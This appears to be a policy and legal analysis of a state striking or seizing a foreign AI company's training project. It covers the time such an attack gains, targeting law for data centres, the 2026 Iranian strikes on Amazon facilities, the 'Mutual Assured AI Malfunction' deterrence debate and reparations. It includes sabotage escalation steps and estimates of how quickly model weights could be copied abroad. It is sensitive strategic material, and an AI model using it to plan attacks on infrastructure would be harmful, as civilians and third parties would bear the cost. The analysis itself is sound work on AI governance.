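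Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in December 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Libya's centrifuge equipment went to Tennessee within months. When NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces in 2011, officially to protect civilians, Libya had no nuclear programme to delay.

Rebels killed Gaddafi after seven months of bombing, and NATO left no occupying force. Militias kept their weapons, a second civil war began in 2014, and rival authorities divided the country. The Center for International Policy says Libya has become a transit hub for arms and migrants. During the bombing, North Korea's government said Libya's earlier disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. State A should expect State B's leaders to remember this if it asks them to hand over their chips in return for a promise to leave them in power.

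### The capture of Venezuela's president

The American raid on Caracas in January 2026 was much quicker. Troops captured Nicolás Maduro in one night, with the stated aim of trying him in the United States on drug charges. The Center for International Policy reports that they killed dozens of people. President Trump announced that the United States would "run" the country until it had a new government, but Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and most officials kept their jobs.

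A raid like this could leave someone in charge who was able to guard a data centre and negotiate about it, which would be an advantage over what happened in Iraq. But the ministry, the engineers and the chips would also remain, so the project would stop only if the successor ordered it to. Venezuela is not evidence of how likely a successor is to do that, because the United States did not go there to end a weapons programme.

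### The war on Iran since February 2026

The American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 aimed, among other things, to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, destroy much of its armed forces and, at least in Trump's early appeals, change its government. The death of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day did not bring down the regime, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April, but talks in Islamabad failed. According to Эксперт's *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*, the United States began a naval blockade on 13 April, suspended it on 18 June after the two governments signed a memorandum, and resumed it on 13 July when the arrangement collapsed. Heavy fighting had already resumed on 8 July. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*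 (2026) reported that American intelligence analysts judged that month that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position.

By November the war had become a stalemate with occasional strikes. Trump was relying on the blockade, and Iran was demanding that he lift it before any talks on its nuclear programme. The Business Times' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026) reported that Iran also refused to discuss sending its enriched uranium abroad. On 1 December Trump said he was no longer looking for an agreement. According to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*, he also said he was not seeking regime change, though it would be "fine" if the leadership changed.

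The war does not seem to have delayed an Iranian bomb beyond what the strikes of 2025 achieved. The Straits Times reported that, two months into the war, American agencies still estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build one. This was partly because most American strikes had hit conventional forces, and partly because few nuclear targets remained that bombs could safely destroy. Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) says Western officials told Reuters that much of the enriched uranium was probably deep inside a mountain near Natanz. A European official said that the campaign had "achieved the opposite of what was intended" by strengthening the hardliners. He spoke anonymously and relied on secret intelligence, but the IAEA's inability to find the uranium supports at least part of his claim.

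American officials see more progress. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that strikes on Iran's air defences have left it less able to defend its nuclear sites if it rushes to build a bomb. The blockade is also hurting Iran. Consumer prices there rose by 85.8 per cent in the year to November, according to The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’*. Economic pressure might still produce a settlement, but that would be more a success of the blockade than of the attempt to remove Iran's leaders.

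Counts of the dead in Iran range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600, and thousands more have died elsewhere, mostly in Lebanon. Khaleej Times reports that Iran fired more than 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf states. Global Rift's *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026) reports that at the end of November Iran's security chief named American-owned AI data centres in the Gulf as targets.

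### Studies of foreign-imposed regime change

In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), the political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined whether countries became more democratic after a foreign state removed their government, using 70 cases from the twentieth century. Generally they did not, even if the foreign state organised elections. Success depended mostly on the country itself, and was more likely in a rich, fairly homogeneous society with some experience of representative government. This helps to explain why West Germany and Japan turned out so differently from Iraq.

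Downes's later book, *Catastrophic Success* (2021), covers 120 leaders whom foreign states removed between 1816 and 2011. Removal made civil war more likely, and about a third of the cases led to one within ten years. It also made the next leader more likely to lose power violently, and it did not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervening state and its target.

He gives two main reasons. The defeated army may fall apart and its soldiers may take their weapons home, as happened in Iraq. The new leader also has to please both his own people and the foreign government that installed him, and the two usually want different things. In an AI case, the new leader might look like a puppet if he kept the data centre closed, but might be bombed if he reopened it.

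These results might partly reflect which countries states choose to invade. The targets are often poor, divided or already at war, and would have a high risk of civil war even if nobody invaded them. Downes and Monten tried to correct for this by comparing countries that experienced regime change with similar countries that did not. That helps account for differences researchers can measure, such as income, but not for how dangerous a ruler seemed or how angry his opponents were.

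Nigel Lo and colleagues found in 2008 that peace between states lasted longer after a war if the winner had replaced the loser's government. Their result is more favourable than Downes's partly because they studied different cases. They looked at states that had just fought a war, while many of Downes's cases involved a coup or a brief intervention.

None of these studies measured whether a new government abandons a dangerous technology, which is what State A most wants to know. The occupation of Germany and Japan after 1945 is the best evidence that one can. Allied teams seized German uranium and detained leading physicists, American soldiers dumped Japan's cyclotrons (machines for nuclear research) in the sea, and neither country has built a bomb. But the victors had won a total war and stayed for years. The defeat of Germany also helped to spread its rocket technology, because the United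 States recruited more than 1,500 German specialists and the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 in a single operation in October 1946.

### What an AI company could replace, and how fast

The company in State B depends on imported chips, much as Syria depended on imported reactor technology. If a strike destroyed all 10,000 chips, the company would have to find new ones, along with servers, cooling and power equipment. In 2025, large electrical transformers often took more than two years to arrive.

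A well-funded company might not have to wait that long. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. The company in State B needs only a tenth as many and could rent them in a data centre that already has power. State B's government could also take chips from other companies and give them to the project. Export controls and pressure on cloud providers would therefore matter at least as much as the bombing.

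The model itself could survive far more easily than a reactor. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about 11 minutes. Someone who received the weights could run them on 16 H100s. American troops needed three weeks to reach Baghdad, and NATO needed seven months to help bring down Gaddafi, so State B's engineers would have plenty of time to copy the model during an invasion.

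A sudden strike might catch developers unprepared, but companies save their progress regularly because chips fail, and a careful company would keep a copy elsewhere. The staff would also remember what worked. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", referring to Israel's killing of Iranian scientists. Some skills do exist only in people's heads, but AI researchers often change employers and publish a good deal, so losing one team would probably matter less than it did in Iran.

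### How better algorithms reduce the time gained

Even if every copy disappeared, the company would eventually need fewer than 10,000 chips, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount required falls threefold a year, training that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two.

The true rate is uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated from language models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the yearly factor at about four. The table shows how many chips the company would need to complete the same training in the same time.

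| Yearly reduction in computation | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5,600 chips | 3,100 chips | 1,700 chips |
| Threefold | 3,300 chips | 1,100 chips | 370 chips |
| 5.3-fold | 1,900 chips | 360 chips | 70 chips |

Progress may be slower for small projects. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements separately and found that much of the gain appeared only at large scale. A company that had lost most of its chips would then benefit less than the table suggests. But each new chip does more work than older ones, and AI systems that help with research could speed up the improvements.

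These figures give a rough estimate of the time State A could gain. Suppose it destroys the site halfway through the 58-day run, no copy survives, and the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. Without the attack, the company would have finished 29 days after the date of the strike.

If the company can rent 10,000 chips after three months, it will finish about four and a half months after the attack, and State A will have gained three and a half months. If sanctions leave the company with only 1,000 chips, its fastest plan is to wait about six months for better methods and then train for 11 months, which gives State A about 16 months. With only 100 chips, its fastest plan is to wait two years and seven months and then train for 11 months, which gives State A almost three and a half years. All these gains would be smaller if a recent copy of the half-trained model survived.

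The estimates apply only to this company. If another developer reached the same capability six months after this company would have, State A's bombing of State B would have delayed the danger it feared by at most six months, however thorough the bombing was.

### What each aim can buy

A limited strike could probably delay a company by a few months if it can rent chips elsewhere, and perhaps by one to three years if chip suppliers and cloud providers refused to help it recover. State A would need to hit the main site before the company had a finished model, and no usable copy could survive. It would also need a plan for using the extra time, such as an agreement with State B on inspections. Iraq after 1991 shows how much inspectors can do when a government has lost a war and wants sanctions lifted. Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 show how easily bombing can end inspections.

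Regime change could achieve more only if the new government kept the ban and had the police and officials to enforce it. An occupying army could search offices, question engineers and seize copies, which no air raid can do. But it would have to secure the data centre before looters or fleeing staff emptied it, and it could not recover weights that someone had already sent abroad. The twentieth-century occupations that ended weapons programmes for good followed total defeat and lasted for years. Using regime change to stop a 58-day training run would also risk civil war, when State B's existing government could close the project in an afternoon.

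## What may be attacked and how a conflict might escalate

Suppose the Security Council has authorised State A to use force against the company's project, and State A has chosen a single strike over an invasion. Its commanders must still obey the law of armed conflict. That law applies from the first bomb, even in a 20-minute raid, because an international armed conflict begins as soon as one state engages in hostilities with another.

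### What counts as a military objective

Commanders may direct attacks only at military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions an object must meet to qualify as one. The object must make an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

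Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies these conditions to data centres. "Use" means what a building does now, and "purpose" means what it will do later. A centre that processes military intelligence clearly contributes to military action, while one that only stores the personnel files of park rangers does not. Even a small contribution may be enough, so the question is often whether the attacker would gain a definite advantage rather than a speculative one. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that doubts whether a building is a military objective must treat it as civilian.

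### Why a dangerous project may be a civilian object

The company in State B is training a model to sell, and State B's armed forces do not use it. The model might one day escape and kill millions of people, but that would not contribute to State B's military action. An unsafe chemical plant near a border could kill thousands of people in the neighbouring state and would still be a civilian object. Destroying the data centre might make State A's population safer, but it would not hinder State B's military operations or help State A's own, so it would not give State A a military advantage.

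Strikes on nuclear programmes are a poor guide to whether State A may attack the company's model. A plant that makes plutonium for bombs is meant to arm a state's forces, so a lawyer can call it a military objective because of its purpose. State A, by contrast, fears the model because nobody may be able to control it.

The Security Council could therefore authorise force against a project whose main building State A may not bomb. State A might argue that the resolution overrides the protection of civilian objects, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. But courts hesitate to read resolutions that way. In *Al-Jedda* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate fundamental human rights. The Council could avoid the problem by ordering State B to let inspectors dismantle the site, which would make an attack unnecessary if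 State B agreed.

If State B refused, State A could try to show that the company has military customers. Suppose State B's army uses the company's current model to plan operations. In a war, the machines that run that model would probably be a military objective. A contract with the army would not be enough, because the building itself has to be used for military work. Having trained the army's model there in the past would not be enough either, according to Just Security. State A might therefore be allowed to attack the hall where the army's model runs, but not the hall where the company is training the new model that State A fears.

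The United States would accept more targets than most countries because it also counts objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight. Since 2015 it has relied on this theory to bomb the Islamic State group's oil trucks and cash stores. The theory would let State A attack an AI company whose exports were paying for State B's war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many states reject it because almost any profitable company could become a target.

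State A could also rely on the model's future use. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, give the example of a data centre with a contract to host military AI in the future. If State B's defence ministry had ordered the new model and planned to run it on the site, State A would have a good case. The argument that every government would give superintelligence to its army is much weaker, even if the prediction is sound, because a car factory that can make tanks becomes a military objective only when someone uses it for that or intends to.

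Finally, State A might send troops to seize the chips. The same legal test would apply, because the definition covers capture and neutralisation as well as destruction. The Hague Regulations of 1907 also forbid a state to seize enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Seizure would let soldiers see who is in the building and preserve the records, and State A could return the chips if it was wrong. But if guards or the army resist, the fighting could kill more people than bombing an empty hall would.

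These difficulties mostly disappear if State B's army is training the model for its own operations, or if the machines on the site are already carrying out an attack for State B. The law fits much less well when the project is commercial and dangerous only by accident.

### Proportionality and precautions in an attack

Even if the army's use made the site a military objective, the rule of proportionality would forbid State A from attacking it if the expected civilian deaths, injuries or damage were excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

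The rule does not let State A weigh those losses against the catastrophe it hopes to prevent, because only a military advantage counts. If preventing a catastrophe counted, State A could cite a small chance of human extinction to justify killing everyone in the surrounding city. State A must instead compare the civilian harm with a much smaller benefit, such as the disruption to an army that loses its planning software for a month, which might not justify killing 30 technicians.

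Attackers must also take all feasible precautions. They have to check the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians who may be affected unless circumstances do not permit it. An hour's warning would let the night shift leave, but the company could use that hour to send the model's weights abroad. State A could therefore argue that circumstances did not permit a warning. It would then have a stronger duty to strike when few people were inside, because without a warning they would have no chance to leave.

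### Buildings that also serve hospitals and banks

After a first strike, the company might rent chips in a large cloud facility. Suppose State B's army uses 500 of the servers there and the other 9,500 hold hospital and bank records. Most lawyers agree that the military use makes the whole building a military objective, but they disagree about how to treat the civilian servers.

When an attacker cannot divide a building into separate targets, the United States and Israel do not count damage to its civilian parts. The ICRC does count it, and would require the attacker to consider narrower means, such as a cyber operation against only the army's servers. On the American view, State A could ignore the loss of the 9,500 servers themselves. The ICRC's view better protects people who did not know they shared a building with the army.

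Both views count harm to people inside and to neighbouring buildings, as well as indirect deaths and injuries that the attacker could foresee. If a hospital lost its systems and patients died, State A would have to include those deaths in its assessment, but not the inconvenience to people who could not open their banking apps. Lawyers have not settled whether data is itself an object, so the permanent loss of medical records might not count unless it harmed a patient.

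Just Security points out that attackers rarely know which services a data centre hosts. State A might learn only afterwards that the centre had hosted an ambulance dispatch system. Moffet and Travers argue that an attack on a shared centre may be indiscriminate, because bombs cannot hit only the military servers. If the centre also controlled a city's water supply, the attack might break the separate rule that protects objects the population needs to survive.

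State B must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks, for instance by keeping military data in separate buildings. South Korea did this with its Defense Integrated Data Center, so North Korea's 2017 attack on that centre did not affect civilian services.

### Engineers and researchers

The company's staff are civilians, even if their work is dangerous. Civilians lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act meets that test only if it is likely to directly cause military harm, death or destruction, and is done to support one side against the other. The ICRC generally treats research and weapons design as too indirect.

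Some of the experts whom the ICRC consulted doubted that this should hold in extreme cases, such as the nuclear weapons scientists of the Second World War. The company's chief scientist is not working for State B's war effort, though State A might argue that she is just as important as they were. By contrast, State A could target an engineer while he was operating an AI system for the army during an attack.

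*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), leaves open whether running a shared data centre could count as direct participation in hostilities. It predicts that the question will become more pressing as armies bring technology companies' engineers closer to the front. Staff at a military objective are at serious risk either way. They remain civilians, so State A must count their likely deaths when it assesses proportionality, but it may still bomb the building if those deaths would not be excessive.

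### The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran's strikes in the Gulf in March 2026 tested these rules in practice. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near a third centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Authorities in the Emirates had to cut the power after a fire, and the water used to fight it caused further damage.

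AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, so that one can take over if another fails. Iranian drone strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates, and extra traffic strained the third, according to Halverson in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure*. Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* reported that a dozen core services were disrupted. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, though the bank did not directly blame the AWS outage. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) noted that the disruption stayed within the region, unlike earlier software failures that had affected AWS customers around the world.

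The damage lasted far longer than AWS first suggested. On 15 September the company announced that it could not restore its Bahrain facilities or one of its zones in the Emirates, and was still working on the other two, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. Customers who kept their data only in those places lost it. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* adds that AI data centres tend to be much larger than the ones Iran hit, and so easier to target. Officials in the Emirates have considered putting future data centres underground.

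State A could conclude from the attack that a few drones can close a data centre for more than six months. But the attack disrupted customers' work much less than it damaged the buildings, because many customers moved that work to other regions. An AI company with a spare copy of its model could do the same.

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence. The Guards also cited Amazon's support for the American military. Nobody has published evidence that any armed forces were using these buildings. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

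The three legal analyses use the same definition of a military objective and agree that military use can make a commercial data centre a lawful target. They differ on several other points.

| Question | Just Security | Moffet and Travers | UNIDIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were Iran's attacks lawful? | Too little public information to say | Probably war crimes | No verdict |
| Does it matter if the army has its data elsewhere? | The advantage may still be definite, but it counts for less against civilian harm | Not discussed | Not when deciding whether the advantage is definite |
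| Must states separate military from civilian data? | As far as feasible, in one of several ways | Yes, in separate buildings | Unsettled |

Moffet and Travers' verdict goes further than the evidence allows, because a war crime depends on what the commanders knew and intended, and Iran may have had unpublished intelligence. But Iran's own explanation supports the verdict. If its forces attacked the buildings to find out what they were for, they did not know that the buildings were military objectives, and the law requires an attacker to establish this beforehand.

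### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Attacking a lawful target can still be dangerous, because State B may hit back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace between great powers. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that helps to deter nuclear powers from attacking one another.

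Suppose China sees the United States racing towards superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, China is in danger, and if they keep control, they may be able to dominate China. China therefore has a strong reason to disable the project before it is finished. The same applies if the roles are reversed. The authors give an example of how the pressure could increase:

- Spies collect information about the rival's project.
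- Agents or hackers secretly degrade its work.
- Open cyberattacks disrupt data centres or their power plants.
- Missiles or other weapons physically damage them.
- The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They expect restraint because a government that knows its project will be sabotaged gains little by racing and cannot easily protect the project. Data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and underground ones would take three to five times as long to build and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

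This balance is unlikely to maintain itself, according to the paper. The paper recommends that governments tell one another how they would probably respond, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a destabilising project from an ordinary commercial service. It also recommends that rivals agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first.

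Building data centres in remote places would reduce civilian deaths in an attack, which would help the attacker satisfy the proportionality rule, but it would not make a commercial data centre a military objective. Attacking power plants would be worse for civilians, since the plants usually supply homes and hospitals too.

### What the critics say

A country can approach superintelligence in small steps, which are harder to recognise than a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask which step would make China attack. Hendrycks has suggested acting when thousands of AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. MIRI replies that AI already helps researchers and that its share of the work will grow gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act. It may be too late to act by the time humans are no longer involved in the research.

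Rivals may not see the change even if they agree on where to draw the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the plan gives this problem too little weight. Developers might hide a site or spread training across many places. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recalls a critique he wrote with two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

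Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined rival. Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. An attacker would need to hit far fewer sites while the largest training runs are concentrated in a few places, but his objection becomes more serious as computing spreads out. In the war games that MIRI's critic took part in, which he admits are a small sample, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never stopped them. If sabotage can only delay a rival, a government might have to threaten something much worse to deter it, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

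RAND's researchers also noticed that a government loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. It might as well continue and hope the attack fails. This is a serious weakness in the plan, unless the attack would do wider damage or stopping would bring some reward.

Nuclear powers can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If the United States expected this, it would not take a Chinese threat of sabotage seriously.

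In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these figures gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The result is sensitive to his guesses, as it would be 51 per cent if each step had an 80 per cent chance and under 13 per cent if each had a 50 per cent chance.

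### The authors' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their plan. They argue that rivals would be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, and would do so more recklessly without inspections and agreed warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

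They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. A government could learn from early, limited sabotage that it had gone too far. If it ignored the warning, it would still have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. They say the critics are wrong to compare sabotage with nuclear retaliation, because sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds and so can work even if nobody knows who did it.

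The reply makes one convincing point, that governments have often deterred one another without saying exactly what they would do. But everyone would notice if the power grid went down, while a rival might have to guess whether automated AI research had begun. Vagueness is much more dangerous when a state plans to strike first based on such a guess. Anonymous sabotage has a similar problem, because the victim may retaliate against the wrong country.

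Hendrycks and Khoja add that states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, and that threats of sabotage could then be proportionate self-defence. This is their prediction of how governments will think. Under current law, self-defence requires an armed attack, and a race to build a better model is not one.

Mazarr prefers promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects, combined with better intelligence and stronger defences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI systems and their infrastructure more resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want data centres to stay vulnerable. If the United States dispersed and hardened its data centres, Mazarr would expect China to have less reason to attack them, whereas Hendrycks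 would expect China to suspect an American bid for dominance and perhaps attack before the work was finished. Who is right depends largely on whether a small lead in AI can suddenly become overwhelming. Mazarr expects slow and uneven progress, and his strategy would be much riskier if he is wrong.

### How a limited aim can contain a conflict

The prospect of staying in power gives State B's leaders a reason to surrender the chips and also a reason not to start a full-scale war over one data centre. If State A tells them its targets and its conditions for stopping, they may decide that a protest or a small reprisal is enough.

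The American strikes on Iran in June 2025 ended in roughly this way. The day after the United States bombed three nuclear sites, Iran fired 14 missiles at an American airbase in Qatar. It gave notice beforehand, nobody died, and Iran said it had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs. A ceasefire followed within a day. When the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader in February 2026, Iran answered with thousands of missiles and drones against countries across the region. The contrast supports the case for limited aims, though Iran's leaders and military position had also changed between the two attacks.

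The same history gives other governments a reason to distrust such assurances. The limited strikes of 2025 came only eight months before a war that killed Iran's leader. If State A promised State B that it would target only the chips, State B's leaders could reasonably doubt that its aims would still be so limited a year later.

They would also have to judge the promise during the attack. Aircraft heading for a data centre may have to get past the radars and missile batteries that protect the capital, and an attack on those defences would look like the start of an invasion. If the data centre also ran military systems, State B's generals might lose information just when they needed to know the size of the attack. A nuclear-armed government might fear that its nuclear forces were next and consider using them while it still could.

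State A could make its promise more believable by leaving State B's leaders and their communications alone, pausing after the first strike, inviting a neutral government to verify that the chips were gone, and accepting the same limits on its own AI companies. Delaney expects that a country which sabotaged a rival's AI while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke escalation, and that a mutual slowdown would be easier to accept. If State A kept training larger models, State B would have good reason to think the attack was meant to gain a lead.

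A state that strikes repeatedly will find it harder to keep its aim limited. If each strike had a 2 per cent chance of starting a major war, ten strikes would have about an 18 per cent chance. The company could also move its work to State C, and State A would then have to decide whether to attack a country that had taken no part in the dispute. UNIDIR warns of this danger for military cloud services, which can run on servers in neutral states far from the fighting.

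State B in the example case may have no nuclear weapons, but it may have an ally that does. A small incident could then widen the conflict. Suppose State B shoots down one of State A's aircraft and captures the pilot. State A's public demands a rescue, the rescue requires attacks on air defences near the capital, and State B asks its ally for help. None of this would help to stop a training run. State A's leaders would need to decide before the raid whether they were willing to negotiate for the pilot's return instead of attacking State B's air defences.

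## What the intervening state owes afterwards

What State A owes after attacking an AI project depends on whether it had a right to attack and whether its soldiers stay. After an air raid, it has a few duties that it can meet within weeks, but if the raid was illegal, it also owes large compensation. Troops who hold the data centre may become an occupying force, and an army that has removed State B's government may have to police and help feed the whole country.

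### After an air raid

Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that acts in self-defence to report immediately to the Security Council, which states usually do in a short letter. Failing to report does not make a lawful attack unlawful, but the ICJ said in *Nicaragua* that it may suggest the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. State A should therefore report even if it wants to protect its sources. A useful letter would name the site, describe the armed attack State A was responding to and state when the operation will end.

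The right of self-defence lasts only as long as the need for it. Once State A has disabled the machines that were attacking it and expects no further attack, it may not keep bombing to punish the company or to improve its position in negotiations. If the raid was illegal from the start, State A must stop at once, whether or not it has destroyed the chips.

The Geneva Conventions require the parties to a conflict to search for the wounded after a fight and care for them, whichever side they are on. Pilots cannot collect the wounded, so after an air raid State A's duty is mostly not to obstruct the rescue. It may not attack the ambulance crews who come to the site, and if it is also blockading the country, it must let medical supplies through.

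An unexploded bomb under a data hall could kill a repair crew months later. Protocol V, a 2003 agreement on explosive remnants of war, makes whoever controls the ground responsible for clearing it. Here that would be State B. State A would have to help where feasible with money, equipment or experts. It would also have to hand over, as far as practicable, its records of what it dropped and where. The United States and China have joined the protocol, but Israel and Iran have not.

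### Reparation for an unlawful attack

A state that uses force lawfully does not have to pay for the damage it lawfully causes. If State A acts in self-defence and a bomb properly aimed at the army's servers also destroys a neighbouring shop, international law gives the shopkeeper no claim. But State A does owe compensation if it violates the law of armed conflict, even if it was entitled to act in self-defence.

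If the attack was unlawful, State A owes full reparation. The Permanent Court of International Justice set the standard in 1928, in a dispute over Poland's takeover of a German-owned factory at Chorzów. It held that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act. State A would have to return what it took, pay for losses it could not reverse, and perhaps apologise.

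Much of the compensation for the example site would be easy to calculate. The 10,000 chips cost perhaps €250 million, though they would have lost some of their value. Compensation would also cover the building and the staff killed or injured. The half-trained model is harder to value. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 29 days of training on 10,000 of them costs about $14 million. The company would claim much more in lost profits, and State A would reply that nobody knows what an unfinished model would have earned.

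### The embassy in Belgrade

The United States paid for a mistaken strike in 1999 without admitting that it had to. On 7 May, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five guided bombs. The bombs killed three people and injured 27 (Dumbaugh, 2000, *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*). American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office and had relied on outdated maps and databases. The embassy had moved to the site in 1996.

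In August 1999 the United States paid $4.5 million for the 30 people killed or injured when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an average of $150,000 each. In December it agreed to ask Congress for another $28 million for the building and its contents. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage rioters had done to American missions in China, once it had received the $28 million. As of April 2000, Congress had not yet voted on the money.

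The State Department's legal adviser called the first payment "entirely voluntary" and said it set no precedent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Pay $4.5 Million for Bombing of Chinese Embassy in Yugoslavia*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* describes the same money as compensation. Each government could therefore describe the payment in the way its own public wanted to hear. Accountability was harder to settle, and China kept demanding punishment for those responsible even after the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

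State A and State B could settle in the same way, without waiting for a court. But how well the victims were treated would depend on how much their government mattered to State A. In Iraq, American commanders could usually pay a bereaved family no more than $2,500.

### The award against Uganda

The International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022) shows what a court may award after a much larger use of force. The judges ordered Uganda to pay Congo $325 million for its part in the war of 1998 to 2003:

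- $225 million for harm to people
- $40 million for damage to property
- $60 million for damage related to natural resources

Congo received about 3 per cent of the more than $11 billion it had asked for. It sought reparation for 180,000 civilian deaths, but the Court thought the evidence supported between 10,000 and 15,000, according to TRT World's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DRC $325M in war damages*. The $225 million awarded for deaths also covered injuries, rape, the use of child soldiers and the flight of civilians from their homes, so it averaged less than $22,500 per death. The Court rejected a claim for damage to the wider economy because Congo had not shown a clear link to Uganda's conduct.

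The award is surprisingly small compared with the bill for the example site. State A might owe nearly as much for a night raid that killed nobody as Uganda owed for its part in a war that killed thousands. One reason may be that a company can prove what it lost with invoices for its chips, while villagers who fled a massacre may have no records.

Winning the award did not guarantee that victims would be paid. Uganda called the judgment "unfair and wrong" but began paying the five annual instalments of $65 million, the last of which was due on 1 September 2026. A few days later, Congo's justice ministry said that Uganda had paid $260 million, or four instalments, and launched a first phase of collective reparations worth $120 million, according to allAfrica's *Une première phase de réparations de 120 millions USD lancée* (2026). Justice Info's *The scandal of victims' funds in DRC* (2026)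 reported that the Congolese fund that holds the payments faces accusations of massive embezzlement.

Iraq paid far more for invading Kuwait in 1990. A UN commission awarded the victims $52.4 billion, and Iraq finished paying in 2022. It paid because the Security Council took the money from its oil revenue. Powerful states can usually avoid being made to pay. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation. The United States vetoed a Council resolution calling on it to comply, and Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991 without being paid. Israel never paid Iraq for the Osirak reactor, although the Council had said that Iraq was entitled to redress. If State A had a veto, State B would have little chance of collecting, even with a good claim.

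### Who should hold the chips and the weights

Unlike bombing, a seizure leaves State A with property it has strong reasons to use. It could run the chips at home and give the weights to its own developers. Other governments would then conclude that the raid had been a theft.

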